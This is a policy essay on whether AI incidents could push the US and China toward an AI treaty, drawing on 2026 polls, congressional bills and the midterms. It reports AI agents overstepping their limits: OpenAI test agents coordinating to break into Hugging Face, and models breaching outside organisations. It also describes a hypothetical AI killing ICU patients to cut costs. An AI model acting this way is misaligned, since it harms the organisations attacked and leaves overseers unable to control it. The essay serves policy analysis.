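A terrorist attack using AI would give the American and Chinese governments their clearest common interest, since both countries are possible targets. They could make a second attack harder by agreeing to keep dangerous models and biological materials away from outsiders, and each could still compete in building AI. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and kept adding to their own arsenals. China's cooperation would be essential because American rules alone can't stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese model.

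After a terrorist attack with an AI-assisted bioweapon, a deal on who can get dangerous models would not limit how capable the next ones are. The attack might even strengthen the case for building AI faster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, describes how AI companies might respond to such an attack. They could say that the real danger was bad people, and that the country now needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

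An incident in which military AI brought American and Chinese forces close to fighting would favour a deal, because neither side could fix the problem alone. A proposal is also ready, since the two governments agreed in a 2024 statement that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing laid the groundwork for that statement.

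The same article describes a false alarm in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, saw signals of five incoming American missiles, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. According to the article, an AI system following the doctrine of the time would probably not have been as careful.

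A secret near-clash frightens only the leaders, who can then negotiate without looking weak. Such incidents can stay secret for years. Hardly anyone outside the Soviet military heard about Stanislav Petrov, the officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm, until the 1990s. A public near-clash is riskier for a deal. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, each government blamed the other, and China held the American crew for 11 days. If AI were involved, each could also blame the other's software.

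Armed forces also have reasons to resist limits. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that grades possible incidents by how likely they are to lead to restraints, predicts that officers who have seen AI speed up their targeting will want more of it, and that a rival with equally good systems would only increase their wish to lead. A near-clash is therefore more likely to produce operating rules than a cap on development. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted such rules for their navies in a 1972 executive agreement, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their ships.

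### A Chinese leap, or a warning without harm

Of the six incidents, a sudden Chinese leap in AI would be the least favourable to a deal. Nobody would have made a safety mistake, so blame would fall on the American officials who had let China get ahead, and the remedies would all be ways to catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

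A Chinese leap in AI could also make some Americans more supportive of limits, because the country that is behind gains most from a freeze. China would then have less reason to accept one. However, Eisenhower's advisers supported a nuclear test ban partly because it would keep the United States ahead, and Chinese advisers could support a freeze for the same reason.

News that China leads in AI may shock voters less than officials who had called the American lead large. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was, although many weren't sure. The shocked officials might consider sabotage or a military strike. That danger is worse in one respect than it was in the Cuban missile crisis, because nobody can confirm that a laboratory has stopped improving an AI system in the way that American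 planes could photograph Soviet missiles leaving Cuba.

Warnings from experts, tests or resigning staff do not raise this danger, but they also do much less to change minds. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is discouraging because a treaty needs Republican senators. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI had increased public interest in regulation. This was also true of the best-known warning, the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

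Still, people who give a warning can choose which remedy to ask for. A scientist can say that the danger could come from any laboratory in any country and call for an agreement that covers them all. After an accident, people tend to look for a remedy at the company or in the country where it happened.

### Why AI incidents are hard to read

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for an incident to lead to effective action. The incident must be likely, early enough to leave time to act, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further development. Finally, someone must have a policy ready. The essay doesn't grade incidents on this last condition because it depends little on the kind of incident. It concludes that quite possibly no incident will lead to an adequate response. However, it judges responses against the goal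 of halting advanced AI, so an incident could fail that test and still produce a useful agreement with China. The conditions on attribution and backlash apply to any agreement, though, and AI incidents are likely to have trouble meeting both.

AI may cause harm that nobody can quickly trace to it. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, and still expects the event to cause mostly confusion. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One would report a power cut, another a bad software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have moved on.

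A pandemic would be even harder to link to AI. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and after an AI-assisted attack they would have to trace the virus and then show that a model had helped to make it. The AI company's records might prove this, if it had kept them and agreed to hand them over. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts and models, or run a model on a private computer. If the company were Chinese, American investigators would need help from Beijing, which did not fully cooperate with them over COVID-19's origins.

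People can doubt an AI incident even when the company responsible discloses it. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that some cynics accused OpenAI of crying wolf when it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The harm may also be too small or too hard to see. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American Southeast. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued to panic-buy fuel, and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* takes this to mean that disruption to daily life matters more than technical skill. It also raises the concern that people will get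 used to AI-assisted hacks if each is only slightly worse than the last.

Finally, an AI attack may increase demand for AI if voters believe it is needed for defence. After the July break-in, the head of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers, and that open-source models were the fastest way to supply them. Anthropic has made a related argument for continuing to develop models that criminals misuse.

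### What survey experiments have found

A few researchers have tested how people respond to a message or a scenario. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, ran the largest of these experiments on 2,000 Americans in 2018. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that all participants first read that an AI arms race was beginning. A random part of the sample then read one of three short articles, and the rest read none. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

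Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the country should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race, by 27 percent. None of the articles did much to raise support for cooperation. Respondents on the whole weakly agreed with both investing more and cooperating, and the correlation between the two answers was only -0.05. Many people evidently don't see racing and cooperating as alternatives, which helps explain how a frightening message could lower support for the race without raising support for a deal.

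Two later experiments with American participants were very small. In the first, 39 people answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, until most decided that nobody qualified. The second tested a crisis scenario with 40 people, some of whom read it and had to decide, as president, whether to attack China after a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Neither significantly changed support for cooperation.

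These null results are weak evidence. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a short text. Support also had little room to rise, because agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligence averaged above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 in both experiments. The statement is so general that many people would agree with it about almost any powerful technology.

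Ninety percent of the conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20 percent of the liberals, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for cooperation. The sample is too small to trust the exact percentages. But if people who favour cooperation on a questionnaire will also order an attack in a crisis, the questionnaire is a poor guide to what they would accept after a Chinese leap in AI.

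Another small experiment asked for forecasts instead of opinions. It recruited 42 people from a chat group for readers of an online forum that often discusses AI risk, and gave about half of them a similar scenario. All 42 then estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation within the next 100 years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four:

- an agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons (48 percent, against 39)
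- mutual inspection of laboratories and data centres (28 against 23)
- a mutual pause in development (19 against 13)
- moving most AI research into a joint project (20 against 13)

Chance alone would produce a combined difference like this about one time in 25. But 38 percent of those who read the scenario also authorised the strike, and people can think cooperation is more likely without wanting it.

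None of these experiments compared different kinds of incident. An inexpensive follow-up could show one group an American AI accident, another a Chinese AI accident and a third a sudden Chinese advance in AI, then ask all three groups about the same treaty.

Ordinary surveys give some hints about what such an experiment would find. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was none of the options. Among people who picked one, more than half chose a partnership, either of several countries or between government and business. This is surprising because 72 percent of the same sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

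In the survey, each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over none of the options. Concern about Chinese dominance had no clear relation to that choice, but was associated with preferring the American government or private firms. If incidents affect people in the same way, one that makes AI look dangerous would help a deal more than one that makes China look dangerous. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the survey compared different people at one time and did not observe anyone changing their mind. A multinational partnership could also exclude China and consist only of American allies.

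*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policy packages whose features varied at random. Americans showed no clear preference for international over national regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People who saw AI as riskier prioritised safety over innovation more strongly. Support for international rules was stronger among people who already favoured working with other countries, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty. Fear of AI may therefore increase demand for strict rules but not for a treaty.

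American voters seem less attached to the AI race with China than their leaders are. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which a majority chose stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead. But they answered before any opponent had accused them of surrendering to Beijing, and such attacks might weaken their support.

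### Does a disaster have to come first?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act on AI safety. He said the head of an AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case because it would lead governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell adds that in the executive's other case, governments never step in.

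The second round of Engagious focus groups gives this view some support. Engagious replaced the warnings from company leaders with the story of the Hugging Face break-in and reported a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the effect may not be due to the story alone, and small focus groups cannot measure national opinion. Nobody died in the break-in, so the groups suggest that sceptics want a real example but don't necessarily need a catastrophe.

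A catastrophe may not bring quick limits. In *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*, Al-Sibai quotes Eric Schmidt as saying that it took 18 years to get from Hiroshima and Nagasaki to a test-ban treaty.

Other people concerned about AI risk think that attention and understanding would be enough without a disaster. They argue that politicians have usually been able to wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not in danger, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. They cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had exploded one. This is a poor example for their argument, because the governments that first understood that power tried to build the bomb before anyone else did.

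There is some evidence that explanation alone can raise concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. However, the audience had chosen to come and was already worried, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book under discussion. The result may not apply to Republican senators from safe seats, though a vivid story might affect more of them than a lecture would, as the film *The Day After* affected Reagan.

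The most pessimistic view is that people would explain away even a disaster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster people survived would come from a weaker system and teach them only about weaker systems. The book cites COVID-19. Whether or not a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, one might have expected it to end the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 that research continued with few restrictions and the subject had become more partisan. A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact", since one person's warning shot is another's minor bug. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

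Yet *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gives a counterexample. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. The policy came before the event, as Kingdon would have expected. That makes preparation more important than the size of the disaster, and according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, almost nobody is working on it. For a deal with China, preparation would include a draft text and a few Republicans willing to defend it.

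Some people in the AI safety movement have told Elmore that "we just have to hope for warning shots". Elmore finds this callous, since the movement exists to prevent such disasters, and thinks it distracts from the persuasion that would shape how the public understands an event. One reader replied that people could instead hope for windows of opportunity, when officials are unusually attentive for whatever reason, and keep proposals ready for them. That removes most of the callousness, but not for the executive Russell described, who runs a company that might cause the disaster and is better placed than most people to prevent it.

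Hoping for a disaster is also unwise for someone who cares only about results, because a disaster would kill people and might not lead to a treaty. A treaty would depend on who had caused the deaths and whether anyone could prove it. If suspicion fell on China, a faster AI race would be more likely.

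## How American voters and Congress reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and the best-known ones began at American companies. Members of Congress responded with bills to regulate those companies, but had passed none of them by the November midterms. Polls found that most voters were worried about AI, though most had been worried before the incidents too. House leaders of both parties did agree on tighter limits on chip sales to China after a scandal at a chip company.

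### Break-ins from July, a resignation in September

In July, OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. According to Liu, Chris Painter of METR gave these figures at the Senate hearing in September and called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal the agents had pursued.

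On 30 July Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. By October, several firms' agents had broken into private companies, research institutions and government agencies, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). By then, OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its newest model over safety concerns.

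Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then said the chance of this happening within a decade was above 10 percent. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on 14 September.

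Coxon's resignation seems to have moved the Senate more than the break-in did. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to the Senate's main negotiations said the resignation had largely motivated the talks. Warnings without harm usually change few minds, but Coxon spoke after two months of real break-ins, so his warning was easier to believe than it would have been a year earlier. He also gave reporters a person to write about and a sentence to quote, which the break-in had not. In August, Engagious found that most people in its focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack. By 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

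### Congress writes rules for American companies

The House acted first, with members unveiling a "kill switch" bill on 23 July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In September, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting a bill that would require companies to build in a switch that a human could activate. This may be the same bill, but the two descriptions differ on who would control the switch, and neither version would apply to a model running in China.

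Three senators worked on a more ambitious bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September people close to the talks thought it could be ready within a week. The draft would have placed a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. A few days later they were discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of safety and send in government auditors.

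*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the senators disagreed on how far to go. They also described the bill differently in public. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which mostly means people misusing AI. Klobuchar wanted government experts to test models for safety, which would also cover the kind of failure that happened in July. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

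Even a finished bill would have met resistance in the House and the White House. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he planned no action on AI before the House left for a six-week recess. Trump said that existing powers were enough, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. In a post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

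Trump used the AI race with China as a reason to do nothing, and supporters of regulation had to answer that argument. Thune promised that Congress could add guardrails without "in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". The argument limited what senators would propose for American companies before anyone had asked them to consider an agreement with Beijing.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to force a vote on S. 2938, a bill they had introduced in 2025 to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what rogue agents could do. This fits a pattern Kingdon described, in which supporters of an old proposal use a shock as a new argument for it. Congress left for the election without voting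 on the bill.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, went much further with S. 5493, which he introduced on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard reports that the bills would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence, in roughly the researchers' sense of the word, not the administration's. The House bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations until the department had staff and rules in place. The new secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

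Some violators of the proposed ban could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). But the United States backs its nuclear laws with treaties that bind other countries, and The Standard's summary mentions no such agreement on AI. As described, the ban would be the one-sided pause that Ernst objected to. Both versions remained in committee.

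On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company also emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass safety legislation. OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing responsible after July, but its position made it harder for opponents of regulation to say they were protecting the industry from rules it didn't want.

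States acted faster than Congress. By 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed two laws, one providing for independent organisations to assess new models and the other creating a registry of AI auditors. States can regulate companies that do business there but cannot make a treaty with China.

### A voluntary accord and a hearing

On 29 September, the day the Senate standstill became public, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside reviews, but the accord has no legal force. A day later, Blumenthal responded to the White House's description of the pledge as "morally binding" by saying that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

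The accord let Trump say he had acted without giving up anything in the race with China. A White House ceremony is also an easy way to make people feel that someone has dealt with the problem, which can end a chance to change policy. Blumenthal's reaction suggests that the ceremony did not reassure everyone. Advocates on the left and right were already suspicious of voluntary arrangements. More than two dozen of them had asked the administration to publish an earlier security framework, which it had shared only in outline with a handful of companies.

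Blumenthal was speaking at the Senate hearing of 30 September, which Hawley chaired. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable for damage, as other manufacturers are: "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for cases where AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. He pointed out that criminal laws usually require proof of what a human intended.

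Liability would give American companies a reason to be careful, but it would not affect a Chinese laboratory unless a victim could sue it and collect damages. The senators did not divide along party lines on China, since Peters, a Democrat, shared Ernst's worry that Beijing would not slow down.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. This matters for any arrangement with China, including the incident channel agreed that month, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident it has not heard of. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

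| Measure | Backers | Status by the election | Reported reference to an agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" proposals, from July | A Democrat and a Republican promoted one in September | No vote | None |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September | Two Republicans and a Democrat | Talks stalled | None, but Thune promised not to harm the US lead |
| S. 2938, pressed in September | A Republican and a Democrat | No vote | None |
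| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, September | An independent and Democrats | In committee | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and six companies | Signed, voluntary | None |

Solender notes that the parties cooperate most often in response to crises, and cites the laws that Congress passed after the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. One of them spent $280 billion on semiconductors and research, and its supporters promoted it partly as a way to compete with China.

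### Were Americans already worried?

Quinnipiac University asked American adults the same question about AI before and after the July incidents. In its national poll released on 30 September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) describes that as "little changed" from the 30 March poll. The question is a poor test of whether the incidents changed minds, though, because someone could be newly frightened of rogue agents and still find AI useful at work.

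In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 percent thought that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The break-in happened before the August poll, so the rise fits better with Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown. It could also be chance, because the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the change is about 4 points.

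Other questions come close to matching but not close enough to measure a change.

| Subject | Before the July break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | 60 percent of registered voters said its use was moving too quickly (Fox News, May 2026) | 64 percent of adults said its development was too fast (AP-NORC, 24–28 September) |
| Caution or speed | 80 percent of registered voters preferred care, 20 percent speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News, December 2025) | 73 percent of adults put safety first, 23 percent staying ahead of the world (Reuters/Ipsos, September) |
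| Rivalry | 43 percent of adults called US leadership in AI extremely or very important (Pew, June 2026) | Slightly under half said the same of competing with China (AP-NORC, September) |

The first two rows draw on Balara's *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (Fox News, 2025) and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The last row draws on a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults. Differences in question wording and respondents could explain all the small gaps between the columns. Most likely, a majority already wanted caution and the incidents changed its size little. Opinion on nuclear testing followed a similar course, with most Americans supporting a negotiated ban before the missile crisis.

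The incidents could still have affected how much people cared. Few of these polls measured intensity, so a voter who mildly wanted slower development in May and strongly wanted it in September would have given the same answer both times in most of them. Politicians probably learned how strongly voters felt from their constituents, the press and one another.

### Nobody asked about a treaty

No national poll from 2026 appears to have asked Americans whether they would support a treaty with China limiting AI. Pollsters asked whether the United States should slow down at the risk of falling behind, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent prioritized safety over keeping the lead, while 23 percent prioritized the lead. Public First polled more than 2,000 Americans for Politico between 13 and 15 September and found them split over whether slowing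 down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Yet 63 percent of the same people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

Many Americans wanted AI to be safe and also wanted the US to stay ahead of China. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 77 percent favoured slowing or stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China, as elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. In a similar result from 2018,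 a GovAI experiment found that support for investing in the race was almost unrelated to support for cooperation.

A treaty would in principle offer these people what they want, a slowdown that does not hand China the lead. Graham found that Americans liked a joint test ban far more than having the United States stop testing alone. The polls of 2026 asked mostly about slowing down alone, so they may understate support for a joint slowdown. But respondents would also have to believe that China would comply, and some would probably change their answer after hearing that it might cheat. A pollster could measure the difference in support by asking half the sample about an American slowdown and the other half about a joint one with inspections.

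Republican voters are less enthusiastic about an AI slowdown than Democrats, but they are not solidly against it. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 percent of Democrats. In the Politico poll, 44 percent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted to pause development of more powerful systems and 40 percent wanted to continue, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results. Nearly half of those Trump voters thought the United States should not give up its advantage in AI to other countries, even if keeping it meant taking risks. A Republican senator who backed a treaty would have support from some of the party's voters, but could not count on it in a primary.

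Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. The poll came two months after agents had broken into a company without anyone telling them to. An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists would fit those concerns better than a cap on development.

Neither party has persuaded the public that it can manage AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats to do a better job, 21 percent trusted Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. In theory, either party could win voters by taking the lead, and a Republican who did so would not be taking up a Democratic cause.

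### What the midterms were about

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 on 3 November and took at least 259 seats in the House. AI helped them, but mainly through opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Local people object to the centres' noise, electricity use and environmental effects.

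An NBC News exit poll does not clearly show that voters wanted action on AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as one about data centres alone, with 23 percent calling the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent calling it a major factor. Under either description, the results don't separate voters who feared superintelligence from those who feared higher electricity bills. The same poll found that 76 percent opposed a new data centre in their community.

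In CBS News' exit poll, more than half of voters called "AI data centers" a major factor. They were not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and other exit polls put the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy at the top. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres near them. But a voter can oppose a local data centre without wanting a treaty, and might be content if the company built it in another state.

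The results do show that siding with the AI industry is politically risky. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups campaigning for faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have many data centres and had long been under Republican control (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". He announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew, but still lost. Republican senators up for election in 2028 may conclude that they should change sides earlier than Abbott did.

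Few candidates had reason to mention China, because a dispute over a data centre involves the residents, the developer and the local power company. But in one poll published just before the vote, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

### What the new majority plans

After the election, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that helps write and advance bills. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members have joined. The caucus wants to curb the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership, and its reported aims do not include an international agreement.

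The caucus could still matter in a future crisis. When an AI system fails or is compromised, caucus members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to establish the cause and advise Congress on a response. A group with members from both parties might reach a shared account of an incident before party leaders settle on rival ones. The caucus has not yet handled a real incident, and its two dozen members are a small fraction of the House.

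Other cooperation between the parties may weaken now that Democrats need it less. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a broad AI regulation bill. In November she was revising it to require more incident reporting and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and she might proceed without him. That could make the House bill stronger but less likely to pass the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes.

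The new leaders have not agreed on who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers. Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects, and a business group called Leadership Now Project has urged them to make incident reporting compulsory. These measures are also domestic, but they would give the government records of past accidents, which negotiators could use to argue that both countries should be required to report them.

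### The Nvidia scandal pulls the other way

On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Huang ran Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied its directors.

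In Lau and colleagues' account, critics in both parties then attacked the administration's policy on chip sales to China, which since December 2025 had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

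In Congress, members of both parties pushed to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions. Johnson had warned in September against smothering American innovation, but he was now willing to stop an American company from selling its best products to Chinese customers.

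The break-in had been public for more than four months without producing a comparable agreement between party leaders. The scandal produced one in about a month because lawmakers could blame a foreign rival, several chip bills already existed, and the annual defence bill gave them a way to enact the text. Chip controls also fit the argument that the US is in a race with China, while supporters of safety rules have to overcome it. These reasons have little to do with which event was more dangerous. If an AI incident exposes both a safety failure and a Chinese theft, Congress will probably find it easier to act on the theft.

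Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the letter asking Trump to negotiate AI guardrails with Xi. In November she joined four colleagues in demanding to know why the president had intervened for Huang. A senator can consistently want a deal with Beijing and distrust it. But a treaty supporter who has attacked Trump for being soft on China will find it awkward to defend him if he negotiates an agreement that requires some trust.

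Chip controls would not necessarily prevent a treaty. A country that cannot get enough advanced chips has a reason to accept a freeze before it falls further behind, and Chinese leaders might bargain to have the controls relaxed. A permanent ban would make that bargain harder, because the president would need Congress to change the law to lift it.

### Counting to 67

The new Senate sits in January 2027. If all 100 senators vote on a treaty and all 56 on the Democratic side approve it, it needs 11 of the 44 Republicans. Assuming full Democratic support is optimistic, since only 17 senators signed the letter on talks with China, and Peters's worries at the hearing show that some Democrats also have doubts about China.

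| Yes votes from the Democratic side | Republicans needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 56, all of them | 11 | 25 percent |
| 51, with five against | 16 | 36 percent |
| 47, the same rate of support as in 1963 | 20 | 45 percent |

Absences would lower the bar slightly. If three opponents stayed away, the treaty would need 65 votes and nine Republicans.

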